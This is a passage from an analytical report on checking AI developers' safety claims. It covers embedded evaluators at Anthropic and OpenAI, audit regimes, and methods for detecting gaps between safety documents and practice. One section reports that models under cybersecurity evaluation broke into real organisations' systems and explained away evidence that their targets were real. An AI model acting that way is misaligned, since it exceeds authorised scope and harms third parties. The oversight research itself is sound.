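| Systems | Nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment team | Selected models, data and records |
| Staff | Anthropic says embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees | For Apollo, approved employees, and others once OpenAI is involved |
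| Publication | METR publishes, with no veto for Anthropic | Assessors publish, but Transluce can't report results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Any non-public information, under the terms of METR's November assessment | Confidential information, though in Apollo's case not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Explaining the limits | METR can disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo and Transluce can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions |

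The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because internal use was one of the main reasons for bringing evaluators inside. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee will know more than the public. The committee is also the final level of appeal for disputes about access or redactions.

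Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo has similar rights to describe its working conditions and considers those rights an essential part of the agreement. Such rights are useful because readers couldn't otherwise tell whether an evaluator that reported nothing had looked and found nothing or had never been able to look.

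### The promise of "employee-like access"

Altman had promised more than this, saying on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later, OpenAI published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

Transluce says its access in the November programme is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Its statement is especially credible because it took part in the programme and has some reason to speak well of it. Von Arx made the same complaint to NPR, asking readers to imagine an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors, but thought OpenAI appeared to be retreating from Altman's September pledge. He noted that OpenAI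 presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning the pledge. The accord requires only an external auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI could keep that commitment and still fall short of the pledge.

OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment and broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

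The reply is a reasonable defence of starting small, and METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic was even smaller. But the reply doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access. Anthropic faced the same lack of standards and, within about a month, gave METR's team access close to that of its own risk assessors.

Between the promise and the November announcement, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. NPR reports that they later said they worried the company was backing away from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face incident. After the announcement, he wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors got real employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and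 said OpenAI wanted to walk it back quietly.

NPR's November article doesn't include OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, and the researchers' worry doesn't establish that their views on outside evaluators played a part. Korbak knew from experience what investigators needed, though a newly dismissed employee may judge the company harshly. Either way, outside evaluators lost a contact who already understood their work. The interviews with ethics staff suggested that such relationships can take months to rebuild.

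### What has changed so far?

The clearest result of an outside review at Anthropic is a change in a document. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey about how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

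METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second version of its review to cover the planned changes. The review improved the report's text, but in the second version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR also recommended larger samples, more detailed answer options and other evidence that could show progress earlier. If Anthropic adopted these recommendations, the review would have changed how the company measures its models as well as how it describes them. Better measurements might show that a model had crossed a threshold, which could eventually matter to engineers.

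Earlier reviews also dealt mainly with documents. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Reviewers who comment on drafts can catch errors before the public relies on the report, but the model has usually been built by then.

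No public evidence shows that any of these reviews changed a training run, an internal agent's permissions or a release date. The closest case is the review of gpt-oss, after which OpenAI changed how it estimated the model's worst-case misuse. If the reviews led to unreported engineering changes, these were most likely fixes to monitoring systems, because METR's on-site work produced specific findings that engineers could act on.

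A larger change in engineering followed an accident. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face break-in led it to slow its work on models for a time and caused costly delays to its research. No outside review is publicly known to have led to a comparable change. But NPR reports that METR's November assessment raised concern outside Anthropic about AI companies automating their own research, and that some people called for new regulation.

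Engineers may have acted on the reviewers' findings even though there is no evidence that they did. Companies seldom publish their reasons for changing a training run, and a researcher who fixes a scoring rule after talking to an evaluator may record it as ordinary work. The embedded arrangements are also very new, and Transluce's team is only now starting. But METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for more than a year, long enough for either side to have publicised a costly engineering change if it had wanted to.

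The reviews also lag behind the models. METR published its review of Anthropic's February report in May, and its review of the August report's section on automated research in November. By then, Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model that METR had tested before release, had been out since September. Evaluators with a continuous presence could shorten this delay by raising a problem with the responsible engineer the same week.

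OpenAI's principles include time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly give software companies time to do the same, which can turn a finding into an engineering task with a deadline. The assessors' reports would be much more informative if they listed what OpenAI had fixed by the deadline and what it had decided not to fix.

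## What is found when AI safety claims are compared with conduct?

Most people who want to check an AI developer's promises have no inside access to the company. They rely on what it publishes, or on accidents that force it to explain more than it had planned.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Several signatories of the September 2026 accord had made promises at the White House before. In 2023, 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

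The commitments were too broad to score directly, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. The red-teaming commitment became three questions: whether the company attacks its own models to find faults, whether outsiders do so too, and whether these exercises cover all the listed risks. A company earned a point if its own published material showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports didn't count. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed 76 percent of the time. The whole team settled the disagreements, many of which were caused by vague wording, since it is hard to say what a company must do to be "advancing privacy".

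The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies 41. The overall scores hide large differences between indicators:

| Indicator | Companies with published evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its models can do | 16 |
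| Belongs to a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Shares information with the government | 2 |
| Red-teams for all the risks listed in the commitment | 2 |
| Empowers its trust and safety team | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. They all got credit for belonging to a forum because they had joined a government consortium, but it wasn't clear that members told each other about risks there.

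The indicator closest to engineering work covers trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with misuse of a product. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection did, on evidence that included safety assessments built into the pre-launch procedure. OpenAI did not, despite its high overall score, though its team may have had plenty of authority that the company never described in public.

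Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, and eleven scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only the lower figure fits the scores they report for individual companies. Companies have good reason not to describe their security in detail, and some of the signatories hardly develop models. The next-lowest score, 34 percent, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Companies have little reason for secrecy there, because a reward won't attract many reports if outsiders don't know about it.

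High scores can be misleading too. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them had no models that generate either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material. The researchers credited any constructive step and deducted nothing for conduct that conflicted with the promise. The rubric therefore measures whether a company has published some evidence of keeping a promise.

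A company that missed a point didn't necessarily break its word, since only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company that earned a point may have been doing the same thing before 2023, so the point doesn't show that the pledge had any effect. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, saying what they did about each one and, ideally, what they would have done anyway.

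Wang and colleagues took their method from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers every year on 100 indicators covering how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. Such indexes usually find large differences between companies, but all lack information about what happens inside those companies. Wang and colleagues consider it fair that companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish. But this means that a developer can raise its score by hiring someone to write up what its engineers already do, which would tell readers more without changing how the engineers work.

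An index may still influence companies later by giving their critics information they can use. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's 2024 study of an older index, which has rated technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. Kogen interviewed companies and campaign groups and found that the index had given social movements clear, newsworthy information.

### New York City's hiring audits

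New York City requires audits as well as disclosure for software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Under Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The audit examines whether the tool favours some groups of people over others. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify employees or candidates.

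*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a study by Groves and colleagues that counted nineteen audits in the law's first six months. That is few for a city with so many employers, but it doesn't show how many of them broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. An employer without a posted audit may use no such software, may have concluded that its software falls outside the law's definition, or may be ignoring the law, and its website would look the same in each case.

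Groves and colleagues also interviewed auditors. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) draws on their work in listing obstacles auditors face, including restricted access to data and disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor. New York's rules left auditors to decide much of the process, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit could also leave out some historical data, such as particular years, if it disclosed the choice. Two honest auditors could therefore publish different results for the same tool.

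In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that called the city department's enforcement of the AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city had found one, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of the 17 might not be confirmed on closer inspection, but even if half were ruled out, the city would still have missed most of the rest.

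If the state's count is right, the city was catching roughly one in seventeen possible breaches. By the economists' reasoning, the penalty would then have to be about seventeen times the cost of an audit for it to make financial sense for a reluctant employer to pay for one.

Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists the comptroller's other criticisms, which include inconsistent handling of complaints, limited proactive enforcement and inadequate review of the bias audits. Relying on complaints works especially badly under this law because job applicants often don't know that software has screened them. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

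### The allegations against Delve

New York's problem was mostly missing audits. By contrast, in spring 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for audits such as SOC 2, of generating fake compliance reports. The writer also alleged that Delve's "US-based auditors" were fronts for dubious foreign certification firms. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) describes the writer as a former client.

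Delve denies this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that independent, licensed auditors test customers' controls and issue the final reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor or take one from Delve's network. It adds that the reports resemble each other because many companies use the same standard controls, and that Delve's ready-written policies and board minutes are templates for customers to revise. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik, the chief executive, later accused the writer of stealing company data for a smear campaign. He also conceded that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company offered customers free repeat audits, began removing auditors who did not meet its standards, and stopped using automation that interacted with audits.

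None of this proves the allegations. The accuser is anonymous, and an accused company might offer repeat audits just to reassure its customers. The news site TechInformed reports that LiteLLM, an AI software company, is seeking a new certification through one of Delve's competitors after attackers compromised some of its software releases. That isn't proof either, since attackers also break into companies with sound certificates.

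Delve's own description of its process shows how little a reader can learn from a finished report about the work behind it. The company says it provides a draft report for the customer to edit, and that auditors then test the controls. This order can be proper, because in a SOC 2 examination the customer is supposed to describe its own system. But a customer who skimmed the templates and an auditor who tested very little could produce much the same document as a careful pair. To tell them apart, someone would have to see the auditor's working records or repeat some of the tests, as the engineers in Gujarat did.

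### A test environment left connected to the internet

Outsourcing can also become part of the engineering. Anthropic hires Irregular, a security company, to build and help run pre-release tests of its models' hacking abilities. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information.

In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. In the most serious case, they got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's instructions told the models they had no internet access, but the environment was connected. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and another company, and says neither knew about the connection.

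The two companies had divided the work. Anthropic told the model that there was no internet access, while Irregular built the environment that determined whether this was true. According to Anthropic, carefully checking every internet connection before the tests began would have helped to expose the mistake, and both companies could have examined the records more thoroughly afterwards.

Irregular made a second mistake. According to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, its engineers named a fictional target without noticing that the name matched a real website. They normally check for this, but the site was not well known. Irregular was also working quickly, typically turning around thousands of simulations in 48 to 72 hours.

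Reading a sample of the records would probably not have exposed the problem. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, a reviewer who read 1,000 random records would have had less than a 10 percent chance of seeing one. Testing whether the environment could reach the internet would have taken much less work.

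Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says that each of the three incidents involved a different one. If Anthropic is right, the problem went well beyond one badly chosen name. Irregular also says that the incident with the matching name involved several of its customers. A developer that hires a specialist benefits from the specialist's work for other developers, but may also be affected by the same mistakes.

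Nobody noticed the three incidents for months. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching about 141,000 test runs. It found the incidents within a day. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had not detected anything. In August, before an outside investigation by METR had properly begun, Anthropic gathered records for it and discovered that its own first search had missed some. The missed records added a fourth incident, from January, to the public record.

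Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The company admits that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Outsourcing plausibly carries this risk, because an in-house programme can easily cover only the systems that the company's own staff run.

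Afterwards, Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside partners, then resumed them under new rules. Partners must now verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, confirm that the exercise can be solved, and monitor the model as it works so that someone can stop it. Instructions should also say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", so that they still apply if someone misconfigures the network again and the model does have access.

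Irregular plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers and check fictional names again before each run. In response to the incidents, Anthropic also stopped using some of its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor for them.

This account of who did what comes from the two companies involved, and Anthropic has already revised part of it. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. METR's agreement gives its investigators access to employees, who may share confidential information, so the investigators should be able to check the companies' version of events.

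### What outsiders can score

If Wang and colleagues had scored Anthropic again in June 2026, its tests with Irregular would have counted as evidence of outside red teaming. The internet connection couldn't have lowered the score, because neither company knew about it and no published document mentioned it.

Outside scorers can judge more reliably whether documents are missing or late. If a developer promises a safety report with every major model, anyone can check whether the report exists and compare its date with the release date. The indicators in the White House study cover whether a company reports its safety tests, but not whether it does so before release, so a scorer would have to add that criterion.

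A safety report published after a model's launch is ambiguous evidence about the engineering, because the publication date doesn't show when the tests were done. The evaluation team may have finished testing before the launch and then waited for legal review, or the company may have released the model first and tested it afterwards. Even a report published on launch day may not have influenced the model's developers, if another department wrote it after they had made their decisions.

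## What evidence distinguishes real integration from decoupling?

Safety documents and reviews can reassure people without good reason. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) calls this "probative blindness". To avoid false reassurance, an assessor has to look for evidence that would be different if nobody followed the safety documents.

A company is integrated when its written commitments regularly shape its engineering decisions, including expensive ones. Good evidence of integration is something integrated companies usually have and decoupled companies usually lack. It should also be expensive to fake, because companies learn what assessors look for. A decoupled company can write a policy in a week, but it is much less likely to hold back a finished model for a month to impress an assessor, since the delay would use up the savings that made decoupling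 attractive.

### Methods from auditing and law

Financial auditors have well-established ways of testing whether a control works in practice. *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, ranks four methods from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and independently performing the control again. Asking staff is not enough by itself to show that a control works. Auditors also have to assess a control's design separately from whether people follow it. A control that wouldn't work even if people followed it resembles means–ends decoupling, and one that staff ignore resembles policy–practice decoupling.

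American prosecutors face a similar problem when they decide how to treat a company that has broken the law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells them to find out whether the company has only a "paper program" for compliance. It directs them to ask whether compliance concerns ever stopped or changed a deal, and whether managers refused compliance staff's requests for resources. If the company outsourced compliance work, they should also ask who oversees the outside firm, what information it can see and how anyone has assessed its effectiveness.

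There are proposals for auditing AI developers but little established practice. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks testing a model and reading selected documents, which isn't enough to detect gaps between documentation and practice. At the second level, they spend months reading release checklists and decision records and interviewing staff about how decisions really happen, so they can find such gaps, but only in the areas they examine. Auditors at the third level review major training runs, releases and safety exceptions as they happen. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a lowest-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more.

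### Nine kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

The ranking below combines auditors' preference for direct evidence with a judgement about how easily a company could stage each kind. Nobody has tested it on AI developers, and the order of the middle items is debatable.

| Evidence | How to collect it | How a company could fake it | Innocent explanation for a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policies and certificates | Read them and check what they cover | Pay someone to write them | Practice is better than the paperwork |
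| Named owners and training records | Get the list, then question the owners | Assign names just before the visit | Someone has just changed jobs, or a team shares the task |
| Gap between managers' and engineers' survey answers | Have an outsider run an anonymous survey | Coach staff or leave out unhappy teams | Managers no longer do the technical work |
| Gates in the engineering workflow | Try to get past one without meeting the condition | Build a gate that accepts any file | A careful team checks by hand |
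| Time taken to fix findings | Compare opening and closing dates | Log only easy findings, or close them unfixed | The problem is hard |
| Engineers' unprompted accounts | Ask about recent work before mentioning the framework | Choose or rehearse the interviewees | The engineer follows the rule without knowing where it came from |
| Waivers and who signed them | Match every release against its conditions | Agree exceptions orally | The rule didn't foresee an unusual case |
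| Dated records of analysis before the decision | Compare times in the computer systems | Write an analysis to fit a choice already made | Staff discussed the problem first and wrote it up later |
| Releases or training runs delayed, changed or stopped | Compare the original plan with what happened, and find the reason | Relabel an ordinary delay as a safety delay | No hazard arose |

Published statements rank last as evidence of integration because almost every large company has them. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2014) reported that 85 percent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 described their values on their websites. It reported no significant correlation between performance and how often or how prominently companies mentioned these values. In the later journal article, Sapienza, Guiso and Zingales (2015) found that companies did perform better when employees saw top managers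 as trustworthy and ethical. This is only indirect evidence about safety, but it is consistent with studies of ISO 14001, which found that certified facilities did better only if they had implemented the standard well.

A commitment needs an owner, but naming one takes almost no effort. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests turning each commitment into controls that a reviewer can mark "yes" or "no". One of its hypothetical examples is the appointment of two people to monitor a safety case, and a company could get a "yes" the day it appointed them. An assessor would learn more by asking the two monitors what they did last month and what happened the last time they asked for staff or computing power. Because computing power is expensive, regularly giving a team enough for its safety tests is evidence of integration that is hard to fake.

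Surveys can test managers' accounts if the assessor knows how much managers' answers usually differ from those of front-line workers. Some of the best figures come from hospitals. For *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals*, Sara Singer and colleagues surveyed 18,361 staff at 92 hospitals and found that front-line workers gave answers suggesting a poor safety climate 4.8 percentage points more often than senior managers did. A gap of five points at an AI developer would therefore be unremarkable. The gap was much wider on some subjects. *Perception of patient safety climate in hospitals varies by management level*, a summary from the federal health-care research agency AHRQ, reports that about 34 percent of front-line staff feared blame or punishment for a mistake, compared with 19 percent of senior managers.

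AHRQ adds that the hospitals with the widest gaps tended to have the worst climates. This is partly arithmetic, because most staff are not senior managers, so bad answers from the front line both widen the gap and worsen the hospital's overall result. *Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals* is more informative because it compared survey answers at 91 hospitals with signs of harm in patients' records. Patients had a lower risk of showing these signs where front-line staff saw a better climate, but senior managers' perceptions did not predict that risk.

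Doctors in senior management gave much the same answers as other doctors, possibly because most of them still treated patients. Nurse managers, who had usually stopped treating patients, were much more positive than front-line nurses. At an AI developer, research leads who still train models may likewise be better informed than other executives.

An assessor can test a gate by trying to release a harmless dummy model with no signed test result attached. This uses the auditors' strongest method, but it doesn't show whether the gate has ever stopped a real release. It also tests only one release route. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an audit correctly finds that a developer's main product is well controlled but misses a riskier model elsewhere in the company. The assessor therefore needs to compare the models that went through the gate with all the models in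 use.

Repair times need a baseline too, such as how long the same engineers take to fix ordinary software faults of similar difficulty. The calculation should include findings that are still open. If a company fixed ten easy findings in a week each and left twenty hard ones open for a year, the average for closed findings alone would be one week. The assessor should also check how staff closed each finding, because they can do so by changing the model, rewriting the report or accepting the risk.

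#### What engineers say without prompting

It is better to ask engineers how the last training run went, and see whether they mention any safety requirement, than to ask whether the safety framework affects their work. When asked directly, they know which answer the company would like.

Research on other industries suggests that comments employees volunteer contain real information. Campbell and Shang (2021), in *Tone at the Bottom*, analysed anonymous employee reviews on the website Glassdoor. They identified words that were more common before a company committed a violation, built an index from them and tested it on separate data. The index helped to predict violations even after they accounted for a company's size, performance, industry, press coverage and past violations. It was most useful for longer-term risk, particularly at companies with little history of misconduct.

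*Financial Misconduct and Changes in Employee Satisfaction* found that employees' ratings of their companies fell by 0.20 standard deviations during financial misconduct. The fall was concentrated among older employees, those in the headquarters' home state and those more likely to be managers. But in the hospitals, front-line staff's views were the more informative. Who knows most presumably depends on the problem, so an assessor should talk to both engineers, who know whether a test ran, and managers, who may know why the launch date didn't move.

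Interviews can also miss a problem because people don't say what they know. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* lists fear of retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, and confidentiality agreements among the reasons. It adds that a whole group may stay silent when everyone in it gains from a launch. Private interviews that staff believe are anonymous would help, but rules like those OpenAI set for Apollo's team make them hard to arrange.

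#### Decisions that cost something

A log with a few well-explained waivers is a better sign than an empty one, which may mean that people bypass the gate without asking. Refused requests are better still, because somebody wanted to proceed and couldn't. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite occasional deviations, but if 12 of a developer's 14 releases needed a waiver, the gate would be little more than a formality.

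Automatically recorded timestamps are harder to fake than the contents of a report. If an executive approved a release on Monday and the risk analysis dates from Wednesday, the analysis can't have influenced the approval, however thorough it is. An earlier date is better evidence of integration, but not conclusive, since staff may have written the analysis to support a choice executives had already made in conversation. If early drafts show that staff seriously considered delaying or narrowing the release, the outcome was probably still open.

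The best evidence is a company changing its plans, at greater expense, because of a safety commitment. Records from the time should show the original plan, the change and the reason for it. Without a recorded reason, a company could pass off a delay caused by faulty hardware as a safety measure. OpenAI's slowdown after the Hugging Face break-in is weaker evidence, because an accident prompted it rather than a written commitment. Smaller changes also count, such as a researcher rewriting a scoring rule because a required review found a way to cheat it.

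### When a bad result is misleading

A developer that has never stopped a release may have had no reason to. Suppose one release in 20 has a hazard serious enough to justify stopping it. A perfectly integrated company with ten releases a year would then have a 60 percent chance of going a year without needing to stop one. A developer that removes dangerous material from its training data may also have fewer problems left to find before release. The assessor can instead look at close calls, such as a test result just below a threshold, and see whether anyone considered delaying the release.

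An AI developer's accident record is also ambiguous evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors that misconduct doesn't by itself prove that a compliance programme was ineffective. An accident-free year proves little either, because serious accidents would be rare even if nobody at the developer followed its safety framework.

A new programme may also be behind schedule without being a sham. SM ICG's *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool* (2019), written by an international group of aviation regulators, advises regulators to let a new safety system mature before they inspect how it works in daily operations. Someone assessing an AI governance programme could likewise return after six months. If the programme is only late, its missing gates should have owners and dates on the first visit, and some should exist by the second. If only new documents have been added by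 then, lateness is a less convincing explanation.

### An invented example: counting commitments

Suppose an assessor checks the 40 commitments in a developer's safety framework and finds that 30 have a named owner. Of those 30, 16 are tied to a gate. Of those 16, 10 came into use this year, and 4 of those 10 changed a decision.

- The 40 written commitments show how much the company has promised. A longer document would raise this number without any change in the engineering.
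- The 30 with owners show that somebody can answer for three-quarters of the promises. The other 10 may belong to a team that shares the work, or nobody may have picked them up after a consultant left.
- The 16 with gates show where work stops unless someone acts. For the other 14 that have owners, the company relies on the owner to remember the promise and object in time. Some of those, such as a promise to publish an annual report, don't need a gate.
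- The 10 that came into use show which commitments the company has applied to real work. The 6 unused gates may concern thresholds that no model has reached, or staff may have found a way round them. A drill could help to show which.
- The 4 that changed a decision are the best evidence of integration. In the 6 cases where nothing changed, the models may have deserved to pass, or the tests may have been too easy to fail.

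An assessor could report the result as 4 out of 40 (10 percent) or 4 out of 10 (40 percent). The higher figure is fairer to the company, because a commitment can't change a decision until it applies to one. But it leaves out commitments that should have applied and that staff ignored, so the assessor should publish all five numbers.

Aviation regulators have used a similar scale for years. In SM ICG's tool, a feature of a safety system is "Present" if the organisation has documented it, "Suitable" if it fits the organisation's size and risks, "Operating" if people use it and it produces something, and "Effective" if it achieves the desired outcome and improves safety. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes a tool from the European Union's aviation regulator with the same four levels.

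The commitment count doesn't assess whether a process is "Suitable", and a process can change decisions without being "Effective". A badly designed test, for example, could delay four safe models and pass a dangerous one. The assessor therefore needs experts who can judge whether the tests measure the right thing. Even under the aviation tool, inspectors of an established system should issue only an observation when a process operates without being effective, but a formal finding when it isn't operating.

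SM ICG recommends against turning its levels into a score, partly because scoring may encourage the wrong behaviours. The count carries the same risk. A developer with 4 out of 40 could raise that proportion by deleting 20 commitments it never uses, or by recording one delayed release under several headings.

### An invented example: how much each piece of evidence is worth

Probability can show why some evidence deserves more weight. An assessor starts with the odds that a company is integrated and multiplies them by how much likelier the evidence is at an integrated company than at a decoupled one:

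*new odds* = *old odds* × *P*(evidence if integrated) / *P*(evidence if decoupled)

Suppose the assessor starts with a 50 percent probability that a company is integrated, then learns that it has a safety certificate. If 95 percent of integrated companies and 90 percent of decoupled companies have one, the likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, which raises the probability of integration to only about 51 percent.

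The assessor then finds a documented decision that changed because of a safety commitment. Suppose 60 percent of integrated companies could show one, compared with 10 percent of decoupled companies. Because this evidence is six times as likely from an integrated company, the odds of integration rise to about 6.3 to 1, or a probability of about 86 percent, and nearly all the increase comes from the changed decision.

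If the assessor had searched properly and found no changed decision, the probability of integration would have fallen from 51 to about 32 percent. That is a reason for suspicion, but 40 percent of integrated companies would also have had no changed decision to show. A release that skipped a compulsory gate without a waiver would be much stronger evidence of decoupling. The PCAOB notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works.

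Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if, among decoupled companies, those with a certificate are no more likely than the others to have a changed decision on file, and the same holds among integrated companies. If certifiers started asking for an example of a changed decision, and 30 percent of certified but decoupled companies produced one, the ratio for a changed decision would fall from 6 to 2, and the final probability from 86 to about 68 percent. Any evidence loses value in this way when companies learn to produce it for show.

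Nobody has measured these rates for AI developers, so an assessor shouldn't report "86 percent" as a finding. The method is more useful for planning. Before spending a week on a piece of evidence, an assessor can ask how often a decoupled company would have it too.

### A protocol: start with decisions, then read the documents

Most reviews of a safety framework start with a commitment in the framework and check whether anyone carried it out. This can reveal broken commitments, but it will miss important decisions that no commitment covered, such as giving an internal agent access to production servers. To find those, an assessor has to start with decisions and trace them back to the documents.

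Hospital accreditors and financial auditors already follow real cases through an organisation. Surveyors from the Joint Commission, an American hospital accreditor, follow actual patients through their care and check at each step whether staff met the standards, according to its *Tracer Methodology Fact Sheet*. In a walkthrough, auditors follow one transaction from its beginning to the company's accounts, using the same documents and software as the staff and questioning people along the way.

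The following protocol adapts those methods to AI developers. It is a proposal that nobody has yet tried in this form.

1. List the past year's decisions about data, training, testing, internal use, release and incidents. Take them from the systems engineers use, such as task trackers and permission records, instead of asking managers for examples. Compare the training runs on the list with records of computing use, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a way to detect undisclosed runs.
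2. Choose about 30 decisions at random, with some of each kind, and add the few that seem riskiest. The company should not know the selection in advance.
3. For each one, work out what people knew, what options they had and who decided. Interview an engineer who was involved, and don't mention the framework until the engineer has finished describing what happened.
4. Now open the safety documents. Record whether a commitment changed the decision, whether staff considered one without changing anything, whether they ignored one that applied, or whether none applied.
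5. Choose a separate random sample of commitments and trace each forward to its owner, its gate and its most recent use.
6. Repeat some of the work. Run a dangerous-capability test again, try to get a dummy model past a gate, and check a waiver against the rule it was supposed to satisfy.
7. Show the company the bad results and ask for explanations, then check those as carefully as the original evidence.
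8. Publish the counts, including how many records or interviews the company refused. Return at an unpredictable time and draw a new sample.

A sample of 30 is enough to find widespread decoupling but can easily miss rare failures. If staff ignored the framework in one decision in five, a simple random sample of that size would almost certainly include at least one case. If they ignored it in one decision in 20, the sample would include no cases about 21 percent of the time. The extra high-risk decisions help find rare failures, but they belong in a separate count because the assessor didn't choose them at random.

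The assessor can also wrongly pass or fail a company, so a second assessor should repeat a few of the traces, like the back-checks in Gujarat.

This protocol would need at least the access that Brundage and colleagues propose for their second level, because it relies on decision records and interviews. METR's team at Anthropic could probably try much of it, but Transluce has narrower access at OpenAI and probably couldn't sample decisions across the company.

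The two directions may produce different results. Suppose 18 of 20 commitments lead forward to a working gate, but only 3 of the 30 sampled decisions involved any commitment. The company is keeping its promises, but they cover a small part of the work that creates risk. At another company, most commitments might not lead to a working gate, while the sampled decisions show engineers taking sensible precautions that no document mentions. An assessor who read only the framework would probably prefer the first company, although the engineers at the second may be doing more to reduce risk.

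## What brings documents and practice together, and when does that fail to improve safety?

A company that finds a gap between its safety documents and its engineering can close it by doing what the documents require. The best-known accounts of this process, called recoupling, describe a school and a government agency.

### When a dormant policy wakes up

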